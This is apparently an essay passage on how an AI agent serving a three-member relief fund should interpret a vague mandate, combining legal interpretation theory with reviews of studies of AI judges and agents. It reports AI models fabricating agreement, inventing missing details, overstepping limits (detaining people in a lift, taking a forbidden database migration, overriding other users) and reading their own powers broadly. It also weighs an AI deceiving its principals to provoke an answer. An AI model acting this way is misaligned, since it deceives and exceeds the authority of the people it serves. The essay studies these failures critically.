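- If no joint answer comes, the AI acts on its best reading and has learned nothing from the attempt.
- The cost of asking is the same whether or not the members answer.
- A single figure for *L* can stand for losses that fall on different members and on the people in the region.

The AI should still ask a divided coalition about large, permanent commitments. If a mistaken embankment would waste 40 million, the gain from asking is 4.8 million even when *q* is 0.3.

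Asking a question can also do damage. The members may have quietly accepted the February letter that defined "the region" as the river basin, and if an AI asks whether the definition covers one doubtful valley, any unhappy member gets a chance to renegotiate the whole letter. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this happens and the quarrel would cost 20 million, the expected damage is 1 million. Even if *q* were 0.6, the question would bring in 2.4 million but cost 2.5 million in total.

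The formula has a more basic limit: it treats members only as sources of information, but they also give the AI its authority. A low *q* makes asking look pointless, but it also suggests that the members haven't agreed to what the AI wants to do. If the AI followed the formula literally, it would act most freely on its own opinion when the members were most divided. It should therefore use the calculation only for choices it already has authority to make, such as which of two approved suppliers to hire. For the disputed 70 million, a result below *c* may be a reason to postpone a question or use the fallback, but it doesn't authorize the AI to spend the money on the reading it prefers.

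### Estimating what lawmakers want, or provoking them to say it

American judges face the same problem, but they can't send Congress a question and wait for the reply. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) argues that judges can remain honest agents of the legislature even when a statute doesn't settle a question. He says they should choose the default rules that best satisfy "enactable preferences", which are the preferences that would become law if the legislature took up the question.

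Usually this means estimating those preferences. Elhauge would have judges look first at recent official acts that reveal what the current legislature wants, and then at evidence about the legislature that passed the statute. A less likely reading is sometimes the better choice. In his example, the enactable reading has a 40 per cent chance of being right-wing, 35 per cent of being left-wing and 25 per cent of being moderate, but the moderate reading minimises expected dissatisfaction.

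Suppose dissatisfaction is 0 for a correct guess, 1 for a guess one step away and 2 for a guess at the opposite extreme. The moderate reading then has the lowest expected dissatisfaction, at 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the right-wing reading and 1.05 for the left-wing reading. The relief fund's members could defend an equal split as a fallback in the same way, even if each doubts that the others had a split in mind.

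If judges can't estimate the legislature's preferences well, Elhauge thinks they should sometimes choose a reading because it is likely to provoke the legislature into clarifying the law. *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (2002) develops this idea, partly to explain why so many rules of interpretation conflict with what legislators probably want. In one of his examples, *Hamdan*, the US Supreme Court interpreted statutes in favour of the trial rights of Guantánamo Bay detainees. The detainees had almost no political influence, so Congress was likely to respond if it disagreed, and it did respond. If the Court had ruled against them, they could hardly have persuaded Congress to act, and nobody would have learned what Congress wanted.

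This works only if there is a "significant differential likelihood" of correction, meaning the legislature is much more likely to correct one reading than another. The relief fund rarely meets that condition, because its members can correct the AI only by acting together. Suppose the AI adopted the disaster agency's reading to provoke the bank, which has the largest staff and would complain the loudest. The agency would be getting what it wanted and could still refuse to sign a correction.

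A reading that all three members hated would be more likely to get a joint answer. If the AI announced that it was returning the 70 million, it would probably have a joint letter within the week. But it would be pretending to believe something about the mandate in order to influence the people it answers to. A judge who provokes Congress has independent authority under the Constitution, whereas the members gave the AI no authority to manage them. They would also have reason to doubt every later reading it announced.

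The AI has an honest alternative, because unlike the judge it can write to its principals and explain what it needs. It shouldn't adopt a reading it thinks is wrong to provoke an answer, but it can tell the members what it will do under the fallback and when. If the members themselves wrote an uncomfortable fallback into the mandate to make sure they would answer, the AI can apply it, since they chose the pressure. Elhauge notes that some US state legislatures have adopted codes that set rules for how courts interpret unclear statutes, but he warns that legislators might write such codes to serve themselves. For the same reason, the bank shouldn't draft the fund's fallback alone.

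### How well AI agents ask

An AI can follow a common-ground rule only if it notices when a decision falls outside the common ground, and language models often don't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given an incomplete request often commit to one interpretation and confidently produce a wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests. In one, ten models asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents using software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. The relief fund's AI would do the same if a form required a poverty threshold and it filled one in without asking.

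Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably help. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, prompting made models either ask about every request or ask vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They instead train a model with one reward based on how much the user's reply raises the estimated likelihood of the correct answer, which teaches it how to ask, and another based on whether the request was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly describes how models without a reward for reducing uncertainty fall back on safe, generic questions.

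Models also differ in how much they gain from asking. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents question a user. On a set of software problems, GPT-5.2's success rate over three attempts rose by 22 points to 91 per cent when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 per cent and gained nothing from being able to ask. GPT-5.2 consistently asked the most. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18 per cent of trials but gained more per question than any other model on any of the benchmarks. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that questions tend to help more when agents ask selectively. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which analysed 700 incomplete software tasks, also warns that unnecessary questions waste users' effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

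These experiments mostly involve a single user, whose answer settles the question. An agent trained on such users may learn to treat the first reply as final, which would be a serious mistake when working for a coalition. The relief fund's AI should ask all three members the same question at once, show each the others' replies, and wait for an answer they all accept.

The AI should also ask about specific cases, such as whether the fund should help the destitute family on the dry hillside before the bedridden pensioner. The members might agree about those two households without agreeing on a definition of "vulnerable", and asking them for a definition would bring back the three it already has. With the question, the AI should state what it will do under the fallback if they can't agree.

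## How consistently AI models read vague rules

Every rule for handling a vague mandate leaves some interpretation to the AI. It may have to decide whether a clinic "protects" a household, whether the text allows a reading, or whether a payment falls within the common ground. The members can predict what it will do only if different models, and different copies of one model, make these judgments the same way. Researchers have mostly tested this on the rules that AI companies write for their own chatbots. These rules are public, often vague, and easy to apply to real conversations.

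### Five judges and fifty-six rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude, each reworded as a duty. Each model received one rule at a time, read real conversations between people and a chatbot, and judged whether the chatbot had complied.

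They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges give the same verdict and rises as the verdicts spread out. If the only verdicts are yes and no, and *p* is the share of judges who say yes, the entropy is

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

Suppose we ask five models whether the relief fund's mandate allows the AI to rebuild the riverside shopkeeper's house, and four answer yes. Then *p* is 0.8, and the two terms are about 0.26 and 0.46, so the entropy is 0.72. A split of three to two gives 0.97, and an even split would give 1. Entropy doesn't show which answer was more common, since four noes and one yes also give 0.72.

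The judges disagreed on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules, and on more than 85 per cent for two of the rules. One of those two required the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

This partly reflects a harsh test, because a single dissenter among five counts as a failure. If each judge independently gave the usual verdict 87 per cent of the time, the panel would be unanimous only about half the time. Some of the rules also hardly apply to some conversations. Judges may well guess when asked whether a recipe for lentil soup indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The relief fund's mandate will at least apply to the questions its AI faces, but "the most vulnerable people" is not obviously more precise than the wording of these rules.

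### Broad readings by default

He and colleagues tested how five models read rules by default. They asked each question with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose, and with an instruction to stick narrowly to the text. They then took only the conversations where the broad and narrow instructions led to opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched. Averaged over all 56 rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, some more strongly than others.

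The broad and narrow instructions were two of twelve strategies, and the other ten came from the canons American lawyers use to interpret statutes. Without guidance, the models' verdicts were closest to strategies that widen a rule, such as giving general words their full scope, and furthest from restrictive ones, such as not adding what the text leaves out.

Telling the judges which strategy to use usually reduced disagreement. On the five rules that had divided them most, entropy was at or near its highest when they had no strategy to follow. Many strategies worked for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few worked for the one about humanity's benefit. These five rules also had more disagreement to remove than an ordinary rule would.

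The relief fund's members could therefore make the AI's verdicts somewhat more predictable by adding a sentence on how to read their mandate. They would have to choose that sentence themselves, because the reading strategy changes which verdicts the AI reaches as well as making them more uniform.

### Better wording and its price

He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five disputed rules. They tested the new versions on one judge model, which applied each of the twelve strategies in turn. Three of the results show how much a few words can do:

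| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property rights and so on | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

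The last rewrite turned a duty to oppose torture into a ban on promoting it, though most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the ban but arguably fails the duty, which is probably why the strategies now give the same result.

The relief fund could get the same improvement by changing its mandate to "do not harm the most vulnerable people". Models would then agree almost every time, but the AI could comply by leaving all 100 million dollars in the account and helping no one. He et al. concede that their method doesn't guarantee that a rewritten rule still matches what its authors intended. So the AI may propose clearer wording and show which cases it would settle, but only the members can adopt it.

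The AI first needs to find out which words readers will disagree about, and asking a model whether a text is ambiguous is a poor way to do this. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by having many raters apply a policy to concrete cases. If *x* is the average verdict on a case, where 1 means the policy permits it and 0 means it doesn't, the disagreement on that case is *4x(1 − x)*, so a split of four to one scores 0.64. The policy's score is the average over all the cases. This method worked on policies designed to sound decisive but divide readers, or to sound vague but produce agreement, while a model's direct ratings failed. A language model simulated most of the raters, but in the one domain where these were compared with real people, the scores correlated well.

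They also found that in two large public discussions, vaguer statements did not attract broader agreement, and seemed to soften strong support without converting opponents. This suggests that a coalition shouldn't assume vagueness will win agreement. It doesn't refute Byers on constructive ambiguity, because diplomats who bargain over one text for eight weeks are in a different position from people who react to statements online.

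### Three judges of one specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied requests in which an assistant could not fully honour two values at once. They had models write the requests from random pairs drawn from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in use. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

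Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests meant to force a choice between values. Another model graded how far each answer favoured or opposed each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged widely on more than 70,000. These figures don't show how often models differ in everyday use, because the requests were designed to force a choice.

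The researchers then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked each whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Across 5,000 answers, Claude found a problem with 48 per cent, o3 with 36 per cent and Gemini with 37 per cent. Any two judges agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers, with an average of 72 per cent.

That sounds respectable until one allows for luck. Taken together, the judges flagged 40 per cent of the answers and passed 60 per cent. Two judges who guessed at random in those proportions would both flag 16 per cent of the answers (0.4 × 0.4) and both pass 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52 per cent of the time without reading a word. Fleiss' kappa measures how far the judges got from that level towards perfect agreement:

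*κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42*

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.42 moderate. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Clifford and colleagues in which different models applying the same written principles agreed 73 per cent of the time. Without knowing how often those models would have agreed by chance, nobody can tell whether they did better or worse than the three judges.

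According to Zhang and colleagues, most of the disagreements came from different interpretations, not carelessness. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot wrote one. o3 passed the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. "Factual" can be read either way, much as "vulnerable" can. No judge was simply stricter than the others, so the members of the relief fund couldn't correct for a model's strictness by adjusting its judgments slightly up or down.

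### One question in nine forms

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His case concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline and wanted his insurer to pay for an injury on it. Newsom suggested that models could help judges because they are trained on text ranging from novels to comment threads, and so might predict how ordinary people use words.

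*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device in a car is a car accessory, and worded each question in nine forms. Some forms reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", some asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and others added a "not" or offered lettered options. The verdict was the same in all nine forms for only 9 of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs. Asking a large Llama model whether it agreed that someone was *not* covered, instead of covered, changed its share of "covered" verdicts by more than 40 percentage points.

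The nine-out-of-nine standard is severe, and some of the forms, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same verdict in all nine forms on only 5 of the 138 disputes, but in at least seven forms on 125. Many of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Three of them gave one answer to all 138 disputes in the plain yes-or-no form, so their verdicts can hardly have depended on the disputes.

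Even if wording has only a modest effect on the AI's answers, a party can exploit it by rephrasing a question until it gets the answer it wants, which critics call prompt shopping. For example, if the bank may word the relief fund's questions, it could ask whether the AI agrees that a destitute family is more vulnerable than a shopkeeper with savings. The AI should settle on neutral wording in advance and put an important question to itself in several forms. If its answer changes with the wording, it has no settled reading to act on.

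### Chatbots as treaty lawyers

*Large Language Models and International Law*, a 2025 paper by the American law professors Deeks and Hollis, lists treaty interpretation among five jobs that models might do for international lawyers. Its two full case studies cover identifying customary law and drafting treaties. On interpretation, it reports only a couple of quick checks with ChatGPT.

The convention against racial discrimination forbids distinctions based on "national origin", and ChatGPT gave the phrase the same meaning as a majority of the International Court of Justice had in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It didn't cite the case, but it may have learned the answer from the ruling. The Warsaw Convention makes airlines liable for an "accident", which the US Supreme Court held in 2004 could include the crew's refusal to help a sick passenger. ChatGPT answered that neither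 ordinary people nor the treaty's parties would have understood the word that way. Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, and a court's ruling isn't the same as an ordinary reader's understanding.

Their larger tests on customary law are more worrying. ChatGPT stated that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea but, when questioned, replied that it had no evidence. Meta's chatbot invented a judgment of the International Court of Justice. An AI that interprets a mandate by what the members did afterwards should therefore cite a document for every event it relies on.

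Deeks and Hollis also fear that governments will publish material to influence AI models. The relief fund's bank could do this without breaking any rule by publishing a hundred reports that define vulnerability as poverty. Restricting the AI to jointly adopted documents would help, but the AI would still have learned what "vulnerable" means from whatever was in its training data.

### What newer models do

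Nearly all the models in these experiments are now old. The study by He and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Purushothama and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-4. Later results suggest that models have at least become less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning answered fairly consistently across different forms of a question, though its answers still tracked human judgments poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than small ones but still occasionally give implausible answers.

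Nobody seems to have repeated the test of broad and narrow readings on 2026 models. The closest study is by some of the same researchers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. The models judged 500 conversations against each rule alone and then against all the rules together.

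The verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. In one conversation, a parent asked about melatonin for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57. The models' overall verdicts contradicted their separate ones more often as the number of rules increased, from roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules to 40 to 80 per cent with all 57.

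When the models had to give a verdict on every rule in the same reply, their overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual ones, so they could combine verdicts correctly. The surrounding text had changed how they read each rule. Some of that change may be proper, since lawyers read a text as a whole and Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires attention to context. But context should sometimes make a rule stricter, and here it hardly ever did. The change also happened inside the models' reasoning, so nobody could check which neighbouring rule was responsible.

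Making the models go through the rules one by one reduced contradictions in three models but increased them in two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Extra training and clearer rulesets both helped. Before a large payment, the relief fund could have its AI check the payment against each limit on the AI's powers separately, and then against the whole mandate. If the two verdicts differ, the AI should have to name the clause that justifies the milder one.

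### Agreement is not correctness

Entropy and kappa measure only whether judges agree. Five models that approve everything have an entropy of 0 even if they are all wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that all five of the OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers interpreted the Model Spec as requiring the models to present any side of a debate on request. On that interpretation, the models agreed with each other but broke their own rules.

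Models can also share a bias. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 hard legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's, but they varied less and appeared to favour governments and corporations. Condorcet's jury theorem guarantees a reliable majority only when the voters' errors are independent. If the relief fund asked five models about a dispute between a government agency and a tenant, and all five sided with the agency, a shared bias might explain their agreement.

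Researchers can check how well models judge ordinary meaning by comparing their answers with people's. In the insurance disputes, GPT-4's probabilities, once adjusted to the human data, predicted the majority's verdict 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". Martínez, using disputes that American courts had decided, found that GPT-4 matched the majority of ordinary readers on 78 per cent of them, and concluded that models can track such a consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that the two sets of results are broadly compatible, but still think that a judge should not rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and can't indicate which answers are wrong.

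The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about how judges would decide without the models. If a judge would otherwise rely on her own intuition and a dictionary, 78 per cent may be an improvement. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) adds that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so courts can choose when to trust it. Among the sceptics, Stein et al. (2026) question whether the outputs measure what users think they do, and argue that fluent text can hide the gap between producing words and interpreting a law. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to the form of the answers, which can leave out rival readings. When a chatbot replies, with a tidy explanation, that installing a trampoline is part of landscaping, it omits the competing reading that the parties are arguing over.

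The sceptics have the stronger argument when a mandate comes from a coalition, even if models become perfectly accurate about ordinary language. The ordinary meaning of "vulnerable" covers all three members' groups, so if the members agreed on nothing beyond the sentence, there is no right answer for the models to converge on, and the AI should be suspicious of a unanimous panel. Disagreement among the models is more informative, because it is a sign that the AI may have gone beyond what the members settled.

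### When the agent reads its own powers

Reading a duty broadly gives a model more work, reading a power broadly gives it more freedom, and reading a limit broadly gives it less freedom. He and colleagues tested duties about how a chatbot should answer, so their results don't directly show how an agent would interpret its authority to spend money. But the relief fund's mandate combines a duty and a power in one sentence, so the AI may pay for whatever "protect" requires it to do.

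In one reported conversation, GPT-4 was running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety, though it later let them out. It had treated its duty to prevent harm as a power to detain people, although nobody had mentioned such a power.

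For the four rules that He and colleagues single out, models tended to read goals broadly and prohibitions narrowly. Broad readings completely dominated for two goals, to minimize existential risks and to support life, liberty and security. Most models preferred narrow readings of two rules that mainly forbid things, such as offending non-western traditions. An agent that read its goals broadly and its limits narrowly would be dangerous. Four rules are far too few to establish this pattern, and the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the models prefer to find that a chatbot complied. That preference would also be a problem, because an AI that checks its own conduct would then be inclined to approve it. Liao and colleagues report a further worrying result for a rule that forbade a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given. All six models acting as judges were less likely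 to find a violation of this rule when they read it among other rules.

Some evidence suggests that AI models do not generally read rules broadly. *Judge AI* (2026) compared a GPT model's explanations in a simulated appeal with those of judges and law students. GPT mentioned precedent 99 per cent of the time and never mentioned policy, while the judges mentioned precedent 61 per cent of the time and policy 16 per cent. On these figures, GPT seemed cautious and rule-bound. However, a model can cite a text constantly and still read it broadly, and stated reasons may leave out what decided the matter. The human judges, for example, seemed to be influenced by sympathy for a party but avoided mentioning it.

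Even a slight lean toward approving or rejecting doubtful steps would matter over a series of decisions. The relief fund's AI took three such steps to get from evacuating a flood plain to donating to the governor's opponent. If it approves each step with a probability of 0.4, it reaches the donation about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent at 0.6. These figures treat the steps as independent, although an AI that has accepted one will probably find the next easier to accept.

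The members could respond by telling the AI to read its own powers narrowly and to apply the limits on those powers in full. The International Court of Justice refuses to presume a narrow reading in disputes between states, but states are equal parties with competing rights, whereas the AI has no rights of its own to lose. The instruction should cover only the means the AI may use, such as lobbying, borrowing or hiring guards. If the AI also read the word "vulnerable" narrowly, it would exclude people whom one member wanted to help, and so favour another member.

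Models don't always follow a named strategy, so the members shouldn't assume that the instruction will work. Before releasing any money, they can test it by listing about thirty possible actions, from renting boats to suing the province, and asking the AI whether its mandate allows each one. They would ask without guidance, with a broad instruction and with a narrow one. Where the broad and narrow answers differ, the unguided answer shows which way the AI leans by default. The members can then add any powers they don't want it to have to a list of things it must ask about first.

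## What AI models do when instructions from several parties conflict

A model that reads a single text consistently can still go wrong when several people tell it what to do. Some office workers already share an AI agent, and a participant in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) compared this to having an intern with nine people "telling them what they should be doing". An intern could ask the nine to resolve the conflict, and researchers have started to test whether AI models do the same, point out the conflict, or pick a side without saying so.

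### Two roles with equal authority

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the relief fund's problem. They gave a model two opposed roles in the same prompt, with equal standing and no rule for settling conflicts. One of the eight pairs was a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Other pairs combined a helpful assistant with a cautious one, or a conservative with a progressive.

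Five small and mid-sized models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, did 20 tasks for each pair of roles. Ten tasks favoured one role and ten the other, so the choice of tasks can't explain an overall lean toward one role. A separate model labelled the answers.

When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models mentioned at least some tension in 96 per cent of answers and called the roles incompatible in a third of all answers. The same models then did ordinary tasks in the same roles, such as advising on whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. Half of those answers mentioned no tension, and only 7 per cent said that the two roles couldn't both be satisfied.

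The direct question prompts the model to look for a conflict, which is easier than noticing one in the middle of a job. But the 96 per cent figure does show that models can understand the conflict and find it when prompted.

| What the answer did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Took one side | 45% |
| Blended the two into one position | 30% |
| Presented the two sides separately | 23% |
| Declined, or asked which side to take | 2% |

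Many of the compromises were lopsided. The labelling model also scored each answer from −2 (fully one role) to +2 (fully the other), and 35 per cent of the compromises were off the midpoint. A second labelling model put the figure at 54 per cent, so the share is uncertain. For the buyer and seller, 62 per cent of the compromises leaned towards the buyer and 30 per cent were in the middle. If the relief fund's AI behaved like this, it could tell the members that it had balanced their readings after mostly following one of them.

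The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Lee and colleagues compared three ways to present the roles: "you are both a buyer and a seller", a separate description of each role under its own name, and one merged description that named neither. To measure how much the mix of answers changed, they used the total variation distance,

*TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|*

where *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of answers of type *k* under two wordings. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The average distance between the three presentations was 0.283, which means that about 28 answers in every hundred would have to change type to turn one mix into another. Paraphrases that changed only the joining phrase differed by 0.032.

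Models were more likely to set out both sides when the roles were described separately, and more likely to take one side when the roles were merged. If this carries over to the relief fund, the AI should receive each member's reading of the mandate under that member's name. A summary that blends the three readings could make the disagreement harder to see.

However, the researchers tested roles in a prompt rather than real institutions, and they told each model to answer as one person who held both roles. Nobody had signed a mandate, and the person asking the question had no authority over either role. A model has little reason to consult anybody in that situation, so the 2 per cent may underestimate how often an AI would consult three real members. The tests also used short English exchanges and no large models.

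### Agents that act and don't mention the conflict

Agents that take actions are no more likely to mention a conflict than models that don't. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave three open-weight models a stored note about a user's habits and a written company procedure that contradicted it. In one case, the note recorded that the user always sends software to an old server, while the procedure required a new one. Neither source ranked above the other.

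The 52 scenarios produced 1,383 runs. The agent did not mention the contradiction in 89 per cent of them, mentioned it and carried on in 5.1 per cent, and stopped to ask in 5.9 per cent. Pandey detected disclosures by searching for certain phrases, so a disclosure in unusual wording would be counted as silence. This seems to make the 89 per cent an upper bound, not a lower bound as Pandey calls it. However, 876 of the runs (63 per cent) consisted of an action with no text, so the search could not have missed a disclosure in those.

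This kind of silence is partly due to format, since a command to software has no obvious place for an explanation. The relief fund could add a "reasons" field to its payment orders and refuse any order that leaves it blank.

Two other studies find that models seldom flag unclear or conflicting instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on nearly 1.9 million replies. When two instructions conflicted and the model followed one of them, it flagged or hedged the conflict at most 2.92 per cent of the time. *AgentAbstain* examined five cases with unclear or contradictory instructions, such as an order to "clear" notifications, which could mean archiving or deleting them. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any case. Some still picked the less risky meaning, which the study calls "safety-by-luck".

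The order of the instructions often determined which one the models followed. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, models followed the first of two conflicting lines in one message 72 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers put the same lines in separate messages, models followed the first only 23 to 63 per cent of the time. A member of the relief fund might therefore gain by having its reading listed first in a shared document, or by sending the last email.

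Lee and colleagues found a much weaker order effect. Among answers that leaned towards either role, 52.5 per cent favoured the one that came first. The tasks probably explain the difference. Laddha and colleagues used instructions such as two incompatible ways of capitalising names in computer code, which give a model hardly any basis for choosing, so order can decide. Roles differ in content, which may also affect the answer. Even so, reversing the order of the roles moved the average buyer-seller answer from −0.99 to −0.17. The members' readings of "vulnerable" differ in content too, but the members shouldn't assume that order is harmless.

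Pandey tried to remedy this by adding a sentence stating that the company procedure takes absolute precedence over the user's note. The two larger models followed the procedure more often, though still not always. The smallest model followed it less often on two of the four kinds of conflict.

The sentence also made the model GPT-OSS-20B more likely to do what the user had forbidden. In some scenarios the user's note forbade a drastic step, such as migrating a database without approval, that the procedure required. The model took the forbidden step in 28 per cent of runs without the sentence and 90 per cent with it. Across all the scenarios, it stopped to ask in 31 of 155 runs without the sentence and 11 of 156 with it.

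If the relief fund's members agree that the disaster agency's instructions prevail during a flood, they probably mean its instructions about boats and shelters. But the AI might also drop the bank's ban on paying suppliers who can't produce a receipt, so the members should list the limits that still apply.

### When the prompt supplies a ranking

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* puts separate users in place of roles. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, describes the AI as choosing an action *a* that maximises

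*Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ F*

where *Uᵢ(a)* is how well the action serves user *i*, *wᵢ* is that user's weight, and *F* is the set of actions that an explicit policy allows. The researchers fix the weights and the policy in advance for each of three tasks.

In the first task, users with different levels of authority send requests to a shared assistant. A chief executive might order a halt to work on a new model while an engineer asks to continue. The assistant must decide which requests to accept and then carry them out. In the second, it guards something confidential, such as salary records, and must serve the people on a list and refuse everyone else. In the third, it schedules a meeting for people whose calendars clash. These are the results for some of the newest of the 26 models, out of 100:

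| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it also failed to give many people answers they were entitled to. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping secrets fell from 99.7 in the first round of a conversation to 91.1 in the tenth.

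Three models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 94.2 per cent of its instructions correctly when the requests were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell less, from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent, while Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4 to 82.0 per cent.

Some of this drop may be due to harder scenarios rather than conflict, because the conflicting requests came from a different set of scenarios. To check this, the researchers tested four older models on the conflict scenarios with everyone except the top-ranked user removed. If conflict were the problem, accuracy should have risen. It rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and about 6 for GPT-4o mini, hardly changed for GPT-5.2, and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody has published the same check for GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3.

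The bigger limitation for a coalition is that the researchers behind Muses-Bench supply the ranking of users. In the first task they tell the model to follow the user with the higher authority, and they describe the benchmark as a test of compliance with explicit policies. A good score therefore shows that a model can obey a known rule. The relief fund's AI serves three members of equal rank and has no rule for settling conflicts between them, and Muses-Bench doesn't test how a model would choose one.

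Models also struggle to obey a complicated ranking of authority. Pandey reports results from another benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, which uses up to twelve levels. The best model got 42.7 per cent of the tasks right. GPT-5.4 got 39.5 per cent, although it had scored above 99 per cent on tests with only two levels.

The meeting task is closer to the relief fund because the users have equal weight, though it is easier than dividing money because they all want a meeting. Even so, GLM-5.3, the best model, failed one time in five. In one conversation, a participant called Rupert said he couldn't meet on Wednesday at 10:30. Llama-3-70B announced that everyone had agreed to that time and closed the discussion. An AI that did this with the relief fund would invent an agreement among the members and then spend money based on it.

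When a single organiser answered for the participants, using the same calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models tested. The fund's members could copy this by sending joint answers through a secretary. The secretary should attach the members' signed replies, or her own institution may have more say than the other two.

Giving each member its own AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Worse Together* (2026), each user in a group of 4 to 16 had an agent, and the agents managed a shared food order or booking. At least one agent overrode another user's choice in 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. The models included Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. Written rules against overriding improved the Claude teams' results, but overrides continued and the teams still did much worse than a coordinator.

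### Whether status sways the model

A model can give three members unequal weight even when they have equal rank on paper. Muses-Bench hints at this with a variant that gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models tested handled this well, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 7 points lower, apparently because it gave some weight to the titles.

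*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* is a larger study of status by Eunna Lee (2026), an independent researcher who was not involved in *Silent Arbitration*. Lee ran six models 200 times on each version of several disputes. In one dispute, two people have the same eye injury and blame each other. When no occupations were mentioned, all six models treated the two equally every time. When one was a surgeon and the other a painter, Grok blamed the painter in 193 runs, Qwen in 171 and Gemini in 146. GPT and Llama still treated them equally, and Claude almost always did.

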